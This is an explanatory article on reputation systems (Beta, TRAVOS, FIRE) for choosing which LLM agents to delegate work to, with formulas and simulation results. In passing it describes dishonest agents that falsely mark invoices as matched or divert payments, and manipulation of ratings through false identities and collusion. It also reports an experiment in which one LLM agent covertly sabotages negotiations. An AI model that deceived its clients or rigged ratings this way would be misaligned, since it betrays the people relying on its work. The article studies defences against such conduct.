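# Reputation systems for deciding which AI agents to delegate to

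## Choosing an unknown agent from a record of past work

A reputation system collects reports about how the members of a group have behaved, turns them into scores, and gives the scores to anyone deciding whom to deal with. Online marketplaces such as eBay have long used these systems for human buyers and sellers. Developers now apply the same idea to LLM agents, programs in which a large language model plans, uses tools and acts on someone's behalf. An LLM agent can hand part of its work to another agent, often one that a different company built and runs, so it needs a way to tell good agents from bad ones.

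Suppose a wholesaler's bookkeeping agent has 600 supplier invoices to reconcile at the end of the month, which means matching each invoice to a purchase order and a payment, and flagging whatever does not match. It finds four agents that offer to do this, none of which it has used before. Agent A has forty reports from past clients, all favourable, but the bookkeeping agent recognises none of the clients. Agent B has twelve reports, eleven of them favourable, and each comes with the output of a program that compared B's matches with the client's bank statement. Agent C registered yesterday and has no reports. Agent D has hundreds of good reports for translating contracts but none for reconciling invoices. All four promise accurate reconciliation at about the same price.

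The bookkeeping agent is the delegator, the agent that has a task and must choose another agent to do it. A, B, C and D are rated agents, whose past work the system scores. Their past clients are raters, which report how well a rated agent performed. One agent can hold all three roles. For example, B might also act as a delegator by hiring a currency-conversion agent to help with foreign invoices, and then as a rater by reporting on that agent's work.

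### How a delegator finds agents

Two open protocols cover most of the traffic discussed here. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, standardises how one agent delegates work to another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from the AI company Anthropic, standardises how an agent uses a tool or a data source. An agent that accepts a job over A2A will usually call MCP servers to do it (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). Under A2A, the delegator can see the other agent's card, a task number and the states the task passes through, but not the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The state "completed" means only that the other agent has finished, not that its work is correct.

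An agent card is a machine-readable file in which an agent states its own identity, skills and address. A2A's developers compare it to a business card. In version 1.0 of the protocol, the card has fourteen fields, eight of which are required. Many hold technical settings, but the name, description and skills contain ordinary prose, and each skill can include sample requests. A delegator can request the file from a web domain, using a path that is the same on every domain that follows the standard. It can also query a registry, which is a searchable directory of agents, or the delegator's owner can give it the card's address.

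The delegator copies the prose from the cards into its language model's context window (the text the model reads before answering), and the model decides which agent to call. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) traces this sequence and points out that all of it can run without human review. The A2A specification gives the delegator no guidance on judging a card beyond checking its format. Ghumare advises builders that the sample requests in a card are "closer to product copy than to documentation", because a delegating agent reads them when it decides where to send the work.

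Public cards are still fairly scarce, and many are badly made. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and collected 310 cards. In August 2026, API Evangelist, a site that tracks programming interfaces, checked the reachable hosts in its catalogue and found 65 that returned a card. A standard client could read ten of those cards. The publishing process does not alert owners when their cards are broken.

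Some registries check the format of entries or remove abusive ones, but an agent that gets one invoice in five wrong could pass all of these checks. According to Google Cloud's *JSON schemas*, the company's registry compares each uploaded file with the public specification before indexing it, and AWS's *A2aAgentCardDescriptor* documents a similar check at Amazon. When the Model Context Protocol project announced the official registry for MCP servers, it invited users to flag entries that contain spam or malicious code, or that impersonate a legitimate service, so that maintainers could remove them (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

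Verifying a provider's identity doesn't show whether its agent can do what the card promises, either. A valid cryptographic signature shows that the card came from that provider and that nobody altered it on the way. But as Guirao Aguilera and colleagues stress, a correctly signed card can still contain deceptive claims about what the agent can do. Ethereum's draft of ERC-8004, a standard for agent registries on a blockchain, also includes the caveat that the standard can tie a registration file to an agent but cannot guarantee that the advertised skills work. So the bookkeeping agent may know who runs A, B, C and D and what each one promises, and still not know which to choose.

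The gap is easier to close inside a single company. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) describes a registry in which a new agent starts as an undiscoverable draft and becomes fully discoverable only after it passes an evaluation for production use. If later evaluations show that the agent has worsened, the registry flags it and warns the agents that use it. This works because one organisation runs the registry and decides which tests count. The wholesaler's agent is choosing among unknown agents that no such authority oversees. Even if it could trust that an agent had passed, it would still not know which of several passing agents to prefer.

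### Trust, reputation and evidence

Trust is a delegator's own estimate of how well a given agent will perform a given task. Reputation is an estimate of an agent's performance based on others' reports or records. Jøsang (2009) notes that one can sensibly say both "I trust you because of your good reputation" and "I trust you despite your bad reputation". A delegator that has worked with an agent for a year can reasonably set aside the agent's poor public score, since direct experience is stronger evidence than others' reports.

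*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, makes much the same distinction. It defines reputation as an agent's public and verifiable history, and trust as private and dependent on context. It also uses "trust" for the threshold that a delegator sets before it will hand over a task. This threshold should be kept separate from the delegator's estimate of the agent. If the reconciled invoices feed straight into automatic payments, the bookkeeping agent may well require more certainty than usual without lowering its estimate of B.

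A reputation can also list skills separately instead of giving a single number. Tomašev and colleagues describe a portfolio of signed credentials, each attesting to one skill, and *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) likens such credentials to licences and certificates. A portfolio would show at a glance that agent D is excellent at contracts and that its skill with invoices is unknown.

A bad result can come from incompetence or dishonesty. An incompetent agent misreads scanned invoices and matches the wrong payments. A dishonest one skips the difficult invoices and marks them as matched, or slips in a payment to an account that its operator controls. The delegator may see the same faulty ledger either way, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that the opacity of work between agents hides the difference. An incompetent agent will probably keep making mistakes at about the same rate, so its record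 is a fair guide to its future work, but a dishonest agent can behave well until a job is worth cheating on. *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models*, by Such, gives the example of a seller that builds a good reputation by dealing fairly on small sales and then cheats on large ones.

The same distinction between honesty and ability applies to raters. An honest rater may be unable to tell a careful reconciliation from a careless one, and a rater with good judgement may lie about a competitor. A rater who is good at a job may also be bad at rating others who do it.

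Reports also differ in whether they give a rater's opinion of the work or a checked outcome, meaning a result that a program or an independent party has tested. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru's *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* makes a related distinction between manual feedback, such as a star rating, and data that a system gathers automatically, such as whether an interaction succeeded. A program can check a reconciliation by adding up the matched payments and comparing the total with the bank statement. It cannot easily determine whether the agent dealt sensibly with a disputed credit note, and for open-ended research there may be nothing to compare the answer with. Checked outcomes can also make an agent look better than it is, because one that accepts only easy jobs will build up a spotless record. Tomašev and colleagues identify this weakness in simple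 ledgers of completed tasks.

### The steps that reputation systems share

The basic idea, as Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd describe it, is that parties rate each other after a transaction, and a reputation system aggregates the ratings into a score that helps others decide whether to deal with the same party. In more detail, the system collects reports, weights and combines them, uses the result to choose an agent, and records how that agent did.

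The designer of a reputation system must decide who holds the reports and which reports to admit. A central operator can hold them all, which makes auditing simple but leaves everyone dependent on that operator, or the participants can each hold a share. Hoffman and colleagues observe that a system that accepts only praise is immune to false complaints, but it gives honest clients no way to warn others about an agent that praises itself.

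Weighting sets how much each report counts. A delegator might give more weight to reports that are recent, come from raters whose earlier reports proved accurate, cover jobs similar to its own, or are backed by a checked outcome. Suppose the bookkeeping agent gives each of B's checked reports a weight of 1 and each of A's only 0.2, because it has no information about A's clients.

Combining turns the weighted reports into a score, and the rule can reverse the ranking. One simple rule is a weighted average, in which *r* is 1 for a favourable report and 0 for an unfavourable one, and *w* is the weight:

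score = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Agent A then scores 8/8, or 1.00, and agent B scores 11/12, or about 0.92. A wins despite the low weight on its reports, because that weight is in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out. Another simple rule adds the weight of each favourable report and subtracts the weight of each unfavourable one. Under this rule, A scores 40 × 0.2 = 8 and B scores 11 − 1 = 10, so B wins. Agent C scores zero under the sum and has no score under the average, which would require dividing by zero. Agent D has the highest sum if the system counts its translation work at full weight, but gets the same results as C if the system does not count it.

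The delegator can then choose the agent with the highest score, or rule out every agent below a threshold and pick the cheapest of the rest. It can also limit the harm a bad choice would do. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tying an agent's authority to the trust it has earned, with spending caps and compulsory oversight for less trusted agents. For example, the bookkeeping agent might send B twenty invoices with read-only access before sending the other 580.

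Finally, the delegator records the result, which becomes part of the next delegator's evidence. Only the chosen agent gets a new entry, so if B gets the job, C remains as unknown as before. Hoffman and colleagues judge a reputation system by how accurately its scores predict the quality of future interactions. By that standard, a mistake in any earlier step can carry into later choices.

### How participants cheat

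Judging an agent by its record assumes that the name on the record still belongs to whoever earned it. Dingledine, Freedman and colleagues write in *Reputation* that reputation depends on linking actions to an identity and to that identity's other actions. Ordinary authentication does not secure that link. According to Such, a buyer can be certain that it is talking to the account "seller1" and still not know that "seller2" belongs to the same agent.

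In a Sybil attack, one party creates many identities and uses them as if they were independent. The operator of agent A could register forty client agents and use them to submit all forty of A's favourable reports.

In whitewashing, an agent with a bad record drops its identity and returns under a new one. An agent with no record may be new, or it may have ruined a hundred ledgers last month under another name.

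Collusion is when separate parties coordinate their ratings or dealings to mislead others. For example, the operators of three invoice agents could agree to hire one another for trivial jobs and report each one as a great success.

Ballot stuffing is the giving of false ratings to raise an ally's score. A's friends might report flawless reconciliations of invoices that never existed.

Bad-mouthing means giving false ratings to lower a rival's score. The same friends might hire B for one invoice each and report that it missed obvious duplicates.

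These categories overlap. Ballot stuffing and bad-mouthing are forms of collusion in Such's classification, but *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) lists bad-mouthing as a separate threat, and a single party with enough Sybil identities can do either alone. It is more useful for a defender to distinguish attacks by who owns the identities. A strict identity check could expose the forty false clients behind A, but it would pass the three colluding operators because they are separate parties. Agent D raises a further problem, reputation laundering, in which an agent uses a good record in an easy skill to win trust in a skill it has never shown. D's record can mislead even if every report is true and comes from a real client.

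### Where language models come in

A language model can fill any of the three roles. As the delegator, it reads the cards and scores and chooses an agent. As a rater, it reviews finished work and writes the report. As the rated agent, it does the work and may also have written the card that advertises its services.

Computer scientists designed the best-known reputation models, including Beta reputation, FIRE and EigenTrust, in the 2000s for simpler software. Agents in that setting typically followed fixed rules, written by their programmers, for producing ratings and acting on scores. A programmer could make an agent lie, but nobody could persuade it to give a better rating.

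A language model that delegates work reads prose as well as scores, and a paragraph of confident sales copy may influence it more than the score of 0.92 beside it. A model that rates an agent may first read the agent's own account of how well the job went. The agent's operator can also replace the underlying model overnight while keeping the same name and record. Text is now easy to produce, and Prost argues that generative models weaken every signal that relies on the mere existence of content. A detailed, plausible review of an invoice job is one such signal. Older reputation models assume that a report reflects what happened, that an agent's past resembles its future, and that the delegator will act on the score. Language models put all three assumptions in doubt, so it is an open question which of the older models still pick good agents.

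## The Beta reputation system: counting good and bad outcomes

A plain average gives an agent a perfect score of 1.00 after one favourable report and gives a newcomer no score. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) avoids both problems by estimating the probability that an agent's next outcome will be good, given its outcomes so far.

### From counts to a score

Suppose an agent does each job well with some fixed probability *p*, which nobody knows. Before any evidence arrives, the system treats every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, a starting point that statisticians call a uniform prior. For any given *p*, the probability of a particular run of *r* good and *s* bad outcomes is pʳ(1 − p)ˢ. By Bayes' rule, one multiplies the prior by this probability and rescales the result so that the area under the curve is 1. The prior is flat, so the outcomes alone determine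 the shape of the new curve:

f(p) = [(r + s + 1)! / (r! s!)] × pʳ(1 − p)ˢ

This is the Beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and s + 1, written Beta(r + 1, s + 1). The score is its mean, which one finds by multiplying the curve by *p* and integrating from 0 to 1. Most of the factorials cancel, leaving

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

In effect, every agent starts with one imaginary good outcome and one imaginary bad one, so Agent C, which has no record, scores 0.5. An agent with a single good outcome scores 2/3, while its raw success rate is 1.00. An agent with 8 good and 2 bad outcomes scores 9/12, or 0.75, slightly below its raw success rate of 0.80. The gap shrinks as the record grows.

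In the invoice example, agent A's forty favourable reports give it a score of 41/42, or 0.98, and agent B's eleven good reports and one bad one give it 12/14, or 0.86. If the bookkeeping agent weights each of A's reports at 0.2, A's score drops to 9/10, which is still higher than B's. The weight cancelled out in the plain average, but it changes this score because the two imaginary outcomes keep their full weight. A falls behind B once each of its reports counts for less than 0.125.

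The counts don't have to be whole numbers. A rater who found a job partly satisfactory can add 0.5 to both the good and the bad count. Jøsang and Ismail also let reports on more valuable jobs carry more weight, so that many trivial jobs cannot dominate the score.

To pool reports from several raters, the system adds up their good counts and their bad counts. The order makes no difference, but the reports must be independent, so the same evidence can't be counted twice. Raters that run on the same language model may share errors, which would make their reports less independent. Forged reports violate independence more directly. If the agent with 8 good and 2 bad outcomes obtains 20 forged good reports, its score rises from 0.75 to 29/32, or 0.906. Jøsang and Ismail did not address false identities. They assumed that the system authenticates every agent and that no agent can change its identity.

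### What the spread adds

An agent with 2 good outcomes and no bad ones scores 0.75, and so does an agent with 74 good and 24 bad. The second score is far more reliable, and comparing the widths of the two agents' Beta curves shows by how much.

*TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) turns this width into a number called confidence, which is the share of the curve that lies within a chosen margin of the score. With a margin of 0.1, the agent with two outcomes has a confidence of 34%, meaning there is about a one-in-three chance that its true success rate lies between 0.65 and 0.85. Confidence rises to 58% for the agent with 8 good and 2 bad outcomes, and to 98% for the agent with 98 outcomes.

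A delegator can use confidence to decide whether to ask other agents for reports. In TRAVOS, it first computes a score from its own dealings with an agent, and asks others only if its confidence in that score falls below a set minimum. This avoids unnecessary requests and keeps false reports out of estimates that are already good. But confidence measures only the amount of evidence, so twenty forged reports narrow the curve just as twenty real ones would and make the delegator more confident in a wrong score.

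### Fading old evidence and discounting weak raters

An agent's quality can change, for example when its operator replaces the underlying model. Jøsang and Ismail deal with this through a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1. Each time a new report arrives, the system multiplies the old counts by λ and then adds the new one:

r(new) = λ × r(old) + r(report), and likewise for s

With λ = 1 every report keeps its full weight, and with λ = 0 only the latest report counts. Suppose an agent does 25 good jobs and then starts to fail. With λ = 1, its score falls back to 0.5 only after 25 failures. With λ = 0.9, it drops below 0.5 at the seventh. But discounting old reports also limits how high a score can go. If each new report has a weight of 1, the total evidence at λ = 0.9 cannot exceed 10, and no score can rise above 11/12, however long the agent performs well.

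Forgetting can also help someone who forges reports. When the system discounts older evidence with each new report, as this formula does, twenty forged reports reduce the combined weight of two earlier genuine failures to about a quarter of one new failure.

A second adjustment reduces the effect of reports from less trusted raters. Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen, in *A Detailed Comparison of Probabilistic Approaches for Coping with Unfair Ratings*, write the discount in a convenient form. If the delegator's trust in a rater is *t*, and the rater reports *r* good and *s* bad outcomes, then the good outcomes count as

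r′ = 2tr / [(1 − t)(r + s) + 2]

and the bad ones follow the same formula with *s* in place of *r* on top. Full trust leaves the report unchanged, and zero trust deletes it. In between, the formula cuts long reports more heavily than short ones. If one rater with *t* = 0.5 sends all twenty forged reports, they count as only 1.67 good outcomes and lift the score from 0.75 to 0.78. But if twenty raters with the same *t* send one forged report each, they count as 8 good outcomes and the score reaches 0.85. A forger therefore gains by spreading the lies over many identities.

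Jøsang and Ismail take the value of *t* from the rater's own reputation, because they think feedback from highly reputed agents deserves more weight. A rater with no record then has no influence, which stops new false identities from affecting scores but also means that feedback from honest newcomers is ignored. This weighting also assumes that an agent that is good at a job is good at rating others.

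### Dropping raters who disagree with the majority

Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska added a filter to the Beta system that looks for liars in the reports themselves. As Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen describe it, the filter compares the pooled score with the range of scores that each rater's own reports make plausible. It works as follows:

1. The system starts by accepting every rater, and computes the rated agent's score from all of their reports.
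2. For each rater, it draws the Beta curve that the rater's own reports would give, and cuts off a small tail at each end, such as the lowest 1% and the highest 1%.
3. If the pooled score falls in either tail, the system removes that rater and all of the rater's reports on the agent.
4. It recomputes the pooled score from the remaining reports and repeats the check until it removes nobody.

For example, a rater who reports 7 good outcomes and 1 bad one remains included as long as the pooled score is between about 0.46 and 0.98.

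The twenty forged reports show how this can go wrong. Suppose that the ten genuine reports come from ten different clients and the forged ones from twenty false identities, so the pooled score is 0.906. A rater with a single good report has a plausible range from 0.10 to 0.995, which includes the pooled score, so the filter keeps all the forgers. A rater with a single bad report has a range that ends at 0.90, just below the pooled score, so the filter removes the two honest clients who reported failures. The score then rises to 29/30, or 0.97. The filter makes the forgery more effective because the forgers outnumber the honest raters and it treats the majority view as correct.

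The filter also removes an honest client with a long record more easily than a forger who uses each identity once. A rater who has reported thirty good outcomes has a narrow curve, so the filter removes that rater if the pooled score drops below about 0.86. A false identity with one bad report stays until the pooled score passes 0.90.

### Weighting raters by their past accuracy

TRAVOS judges each rater by what happened after its earlier reports. Suppose a rater reports twenty good outcomes with an agent, which alone would give the agent a score of 0.95. The delegator processes the report in four steps.

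1. It sorts the report into one of several equal bands of scores. With five bands, 0.95 falls in the top one, from 0.8 to 1.
2. It looks up the earlier occasions on which this rater gave a score in the same band and the delegator then dealt with the agent in question. It counts how many of those dealings went well and how many went badly.
3. It draws a Beta curve from these counts. The share of the curve that lies inside the band is the rater's estimated accuracy, ρ.
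4. It pulls the report towards a state of no information, and by more when ρ is low. Then it converts the result back into counts and adds them to the rest.

The last step changes both the mean *E* and the standard deviation σ of the curve that the report implies:

E′ = 0.5 + ρ(E − 0.5)

σ′ = σ₀ + ρ(σ − σ₀)

Here σ₀ is the standard deviation of the uniform distribution, about 0.289. If the delegator followed ten earlier reports in the top band and only five of the jobs went well, ρ is about 0.01. The twenty good outcomes the rater reported then count as roughly 0.04 of a good outcome.

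The adjustment to σ stops raters from gaining influence by claiming to have seen a huge number of outcomes. In an example from Teacy and colleagues, an agent has a score of 0.66 from about 800 outcomes. If one rater then reports about 10,000 outcomes, half of them bad, the score falls to 0.51 without any adjustment.

TRAVOS discounts inaccurate reports regardless of why the rater was wrong. For example, an agent may give important clients better service, in which case an honest report from an important client will mislead a small one. When the small client's later experience doesn't match the report, TRAVOS will give the report less weight, just as it would a lie.

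A rater with no history gets a low weight instead of none. With five bands, ρ starts at 0.2, and twenty unknown raters who each forged one report would raise the score only from 0.75 to about 0.77.

### How the two defences performed in tests

Teacy and colleagues compared TRAVOS with the filtered Beta system in a simulated market with 20 raters and 101 providers, whose true success rates ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A consumer with no experience of the providers had to estimate every success rate from the raters' reports. In separate experiments, all, half or none of the raters were accurate. Inaccurate raters either added random noise to their reports or lied as misleadingly as possible, turning a score of 0.9 into 0.1. Each result is an average over 50 runs. The benchmark was a consumer that always guessed 0.5, whose average error would be about 0.25.

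When any raters lied, TRAVOS's error was never larger than the filter's. It also fell as the consumer gained experience with the raters, while the filter's error stayed constant because the filter keeps no record of past accuracy. Both methods beat the fixed guess of 0.5 when half the raters lied, but both did worse than it when all of them lied, though TRAVOS's error was smaller. The filter had a small advantage when every rater was noisy and the consumer had fewer than ten past interactions with each. The noise averaged out to zero, so the majority was a good guide.

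The designers ran this test themselves, and their liars followed a fixed rule. In *Robustness of Trust Models and Combinations for Handling Unfair Ratings*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tried both defences against raters with more varied tactics. In their simulated market, 20 buyers each made one purchase a day for 100 days and rated the seller after each one. Two large sellers, one honest and one dishonest, took half of the trade. Either 6 or 14 of the buyers were dishonest and worked to promote the dishonest large seller. Some lied from the start. Others rated the smaller sellers fairly until they had built up trust, and then lied. A third group took a new identity every day.

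Each defence's score is the honest large seller's lead in sales over the dishonest large seller, divided by the largest possible lead. The score is 1 when honest buyers always choose the honest large seller and −1 when they always choose the dishonest one. Each score is an average over 50 runs.

| Lying raters | Majority filter | TRAVOS |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20, lying from the start | 0.84 | 0.96 |
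| 6 of 20, fair at first | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 6 of 20, new identity daily | −0.48 | 0.98 |
| 14 of 20, lying from the start | −0.98 | 0.66 |
| 14 of 20, fair at first | −0.63 | −0.60 |
| 14 of 20, new identity daily | −0.60 | −1.00 |

A lying majority defeats the filter almost completely, as the worked example suggests. Even a minority of liars defeats it if they change identities every day, because the filter keeps their one-report accounts and removes honest buyers with long records.

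TRAVOS can handle a majority of raters who lie from the start, because buyers learn from experience to discount their ratings. However, it fails if the majority rates fairly at first and then lies when it matters. The fair ratings raise trust in these raters slightly above neutral, and fourteen slightly trusted liars outweigh six honest buyers. When only six raters used this tactic, the trust estimates for them were also wrong, but they were too few to change the choice of seller.

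The score of −1.00 against daily new identities probably understates how well the original TRAVOS would perform. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues started every new rater at a trust of 0.5 and multiplied the rater's counts by that figure, while the original method with five bands starts at 0.2 and shrinks reports by a different formula. The result still shows that performance depends heavily on how much a system trusts new raters.

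Combining the defences helped when the accuracy check came first. When the researchers dropped every rater whose TRAVOS trust was below 0.5 and then applied the majority filter, the result rose to 0.91 against a majority lying from the start and to 0.98 against daily new identities. When they applied the filter first, the result against the lying majority was −1.01, because the filter had already removed the honest raters. (Values can slightly exceed 1 in size because the large sellers' share of trade varied by chance.) Neither order stopped the raters who were fair at first; the results were −0.57 and −0.55.

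A more basic limitation for a delegator that picks agents from a public directory is that TRAVOS requires a history with the raters. The bookkeeping agent has never dealt with any of A's clients. Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen found that the filter outperformed TRAVOS when buyers had little experience with sellers and most raters were honest. They also found that TRAVOS did badly when sellers varied their behaviour widely, which a seller can do on purpose by timing its cheating. Teacy and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes stable behaviour and say this assumption is unsafe in many cases.

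### Language models as counters of events

The Beta system depends on a judgment of what counts as a good or bad outcome. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, used language models to make that judgment and ordinary code to do the arithmetic.

In their experiment, five LLM agents negotiated over project decisions such as where to build and how much to spend. Each deal covered five issues with four options each and needed the support of four agents. One agent wanted every negotiation to fail and had to hide this behind plausible objections. The other four could always find a deal they all accepted and pass it without the saboteur's vote. The same five agents played 20 games in a row, and the researchers repeated the series ten times for each condition. Between games, the agents kept only their trust scores for one another, not the transcripts.

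After each game, every agent read the public record and counted the positive and negative events for each of the others. For example, keeping a commitment counted as positive, and rejecting a previously endorsed deal without a relevant explanation counted as negative. Firmness or refusal alone did not count. The code scaled the counts so that each game with any evidence added exactly one unit, applied a forgetting factor of 0.9, and computed the Beta score. Each agent kept its evidence private, so the study does not test pooled ratings, and ballot stuffing could not occur.

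The researchers compared this with two methods in which the language model also produced the score. In one, it rated the others on five prescribed measures of obstruction and chose how to weight them. In the other, it picked its own criteria. The main results cover two models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, so newer models may do better.

An agent detected the saboteur if it gave the saboteur a lower score than everyone else. In the main setting, with two stubborn negotiators and two more flexible ones, the Beta method succeeded in 89.5 to 95.4% of assessments. Gemini succeeded in about 98% using its own criteria but only 74 to 77% using the prescribed measures, while Grok succeeded in 95 to 97% using the prescribed measures and 75 to 89% using its own criteria. The Beta method was never the best for either model, but it was the only one that stayed above 89% for both, so it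 is the safer choice for a developer who doesn't know which method suits a given model.

Honest agents ended up at 0.75 to 0.80 under the Beta method, but the saboteur stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, about the score a stranger would have. The agents recorded plenty of good behaviour by honest partners and much less bad behaviour by the saboteur. Ranking the five agents by score exposed the saboteur, but a rule that rejected only agents with very low scores would have missed it.

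Detecting the saboteur did not lead to significantly more deals, whichever scoring method was used, when agents received trust scores without advice on using them. Sarker and colleagues then added written guidance on how to use the scores when proposing and voting. In a second setting, with one stubborn negotiator and three flexible ones, Grok agents reached agreement in 45.5% of games with no scores, 35.5% with Beta scores alone, and 68.5% with Beta scores and guidance. Random scores with the same guidance brought no significant gain, so the guidance helped only when the scores were informative. Gemini agents gained much less from the guidance, and in most cases where their votes blocked an acceptable deal, they had ignored their trust scores or set them aside.

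To distinguish guidance's effect on the Beta scores from its effect on how agents used them, the researchers replayed the scores formed by unguided Grok agents to guided ones. Agreement rose from 35.5% to 66.0%, even though the scores were the same.

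## FIRE: combining experience, witnesses, roles and references

The Beta formula can score any agent that a delegator has reports on, but a delegator that has just joined a system may have none, because it has hired nobody and may not know who has. *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) presents a model called FIRE for this situation. The name combines "fides", Latin for trust, with "reputation".

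FIRE is designed for open systems, in which agents belong to different owners and can join or leave at any time. No agent can know the whole system, and no central authority controls it. An agent may also be unwilling to rely on a reputation service that someone else runs. Each delegator therefore computes its own scores, using four sources of evidence so that it can still form an estimate when some are missing.

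### The four sources

**Interaction trust** comes from the delegator's own dealings with an agent. After each job, the delegator rates the agent from −1 to +1 on a named term, such as accuracy or punctuality. The delegator stores only its latest ratings of each agent, up to ten in the tests.

**Role-based trust** comes from rules that the delegator's owner writes about relationships between agents. For example, the wholesaler could write a rule that any agent run by its own accountancy firm is expected to score +0.8 at reconciling invoices. Each rule also has an influence between 0 and 1, which reflects how firmly the owner believes it. In one of the article's examples, a buyer expects ordinary sellers to deliver slightly lower quality than agreed (−0.2) but only weakly believes this (0.3).

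**Witness reputation** comes from raters that have dealt with the agent before. The delegator finds these witnesses through a referral search, which Huynh and colleagues adapted from work by Yu and Singh:

1. The delegator asks a few of its acquaintances for ratings of the agent, choosing those most likely to know it.
2. An acquaintance that has dealt with the agent sends back its ratings.
3. An acquaintance that has not dealt with the agent names a few of its own acquaintances, and the delegator asks them next.
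4. The search ends when the delegator has enough witnesses or the chain of referrals reaches a maximum length.

In the tests, each query went to two acquaintances and chains stopped at a length of five. One search could therefore reach at most 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 agents.

**Certified reputation** comes from references that the rated agent itself presents. After each job, the agent asks its client for a signed rating, and it keeps the best ones. A delegator considering the agent asks to see them. Even a new delegator can use these references, because it doesn't have to search for witnesses.

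### From ratings to a score

Each source produces a trust value, which is the weighted mean of its ratings, calculated like the weighted average for agents A and B earlier. For role-based trust, the weight *w* is the rule's influence. For the other three sources, it depends on the rating's age:

w = exp(−age/λ)

The constant λ sets how quickly ratings fade. To give ratings a half-life of five days, the designer sets λ to 5/ln 2, or about 7.2 days. Suppose a delegator rated an agent +0.8 today, +0.6 five days ago and −0.4 ten days ago. The weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the trust value is

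(0.8 + 0.3 − 0.1) / 1.75 = 0.57

The plain average of the three ratings is 0.33. FIRE gives a higher value because the bad job is the oldest.

FIRE took its interaction trust from Regret, an earlier model by Sabater and Sierra, but changed how a rating's weight depends on its age. Regret weights a rating by its date, counted from the system's start. A rating from day 2 therefore has twice the weight of one from day 1, while ratings from days 100 and 101 have almost equal weight. In FIRE, a one-day difference in age always changes the weight by the same proportion.

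Like TRAVOS with its confidence figure, FIRE also indicates how far a delegator can rely on each trust value. It calculates this reliability by multiplying two measures. The first rises with the total weight of the ratings:

rating reliability = 1 − exp[−γ(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)]

Huynh and colleagues set γ to ln 2, so one fresh rating gives 0.5 and two give 0.75. The second measure falls when the ratings disagree:

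deviation reliability = 1 − ½ × (weighted average distance of the ratings from the trust value)

In the example, the rating reliability of 0.70 and the deviation reliability of 0.86 multiply to give an overall reliability of 0.61. A single rating of +0.8 from thirty days ago would still give a trust value of 0.8, but with a reliability of about 0.01.

To combine the four sources, FIRE takes another weighted mean. The weight of each source is its reliability times a coefficient that the owner chooses. The article uses 2 for interaction trust, 2 for role-based trust, 1 for witnesses and 0.5 for references, which it expects to exaggerate. Suppose the agent in the example also presents ten references of +1.0, all issued today, and the delegator has no witnesses or rules. The references have a reliability of almost 1, so the overall value is

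(2 × 0.61 × 0.57 + 0.5 × 1 × 1.0) / (2 × 0.61 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.70

The low coefficient limits the references' influence here, but it cancels out when references are the only evidence, so a stranger with the same ten references scores 1.0. The stranger's overall reliability is lower, at 0.09 compared with 0.31 for the known agent. Overall reliability is the sum of the four weights divided by the sum of the four coefficients. In the article's simulation, however, consumers chose among scored providers by trust value alone, and a delegator that did the same would prefer the stranger.

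### The simulated market

Huynh and colleagues tested FIRE in a market with 100 providers of a single service. Each job gave the consumer a utility between −10 and +10. The 10 good providers averaged between 5 and 10, the 40 ordinary ones between 0 and 5, and the 45 bad ones between −10 and 0. The other 5 varied at random. The agents were scattered over a sphere, and a provider's quality fell when it served a consumer outside its normal range, so two honest consumers could rate the same provider differently. Each trust model had 500 consumers, who tried unknown providers less often as they learned.

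The main comparison was with SPORAS, a centralised model by Zacharia and Maes. It keeps one public reputation for each agent, updates it after every rating, and starts newcomers at the lowest value. After the first few interactions, consumers using FIRE gained about two units more per job than those using SPORAS, even though they had far less information. After ten rounds, a FIRE estimate used 3.3 ratings on average, compared with 15.6 for SPORAS. A third group of consumers chose providers at random and did worst.

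The article attributes this lead to the extra weight FIRE gives to the consumer's own experience, which already reflects the consumer's distance from the provider. SPORAS mixes ratings from near and distant consumers, so the market's design somewhat favoured FIRE. If each provider had served all consumers equally well, SPORAS would probably have gained more from its larger pool of ratings.

The researchers did not run the full Regret model because most of it depends on a map of the social relationships between agents. The market had no such map, and Regret includes no method for building one. They argued that without one, Regret would perform like FIRE's interaction trust alone. Consumers that used only interaction trust did worse than those that added either witnesses or references. This is evidence against relying only on direct experience, but it does not show how Regret would perform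 with a good social map.

Two experiments recorded the average utility of consumers' first few jobs:

| Experiment | Trust model | 1st job | 3rd job | 5th job | 10th job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE against SPORAS | SPORAS | 0.20 | 1.80 | 3.53 | 3.62 |
| FIRE against SPORAS | FIRE | −0.16 | 2.30 | 5.06 | 5.53 |
| Value of references | FIRE without references | −0.50 | −0.35 | 0.40 | 2.57 |
| Value of references | FIRE with references | 0.71 | 2.94 | 5.02 | 5.89 |

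References made the largest difference in the early jobs, when consumers had little experience of their own. A simulation in which consumers added references to their own experience also ran about 15 times faster than one in which they added witnesses, because consumers didn't have to search for witnesses.

The benefit was shorter-lived in 2004, when Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt tested the model in *FIRE* with only 10 bad providers, 55 ordinary ones and 25 that varied at random. References added 1.5 units on the first job, but consumers without them caught up after 44 jobs. From then on, the group with references occasionally fell slightly behind, because providers showed only their best ratings. In the 2006 market, with 45 bad providers, the group with references stayed ahead throughout. The two versions of the model also used different reliability formulas, so the mix of providers may not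 be the only reason for the difference.

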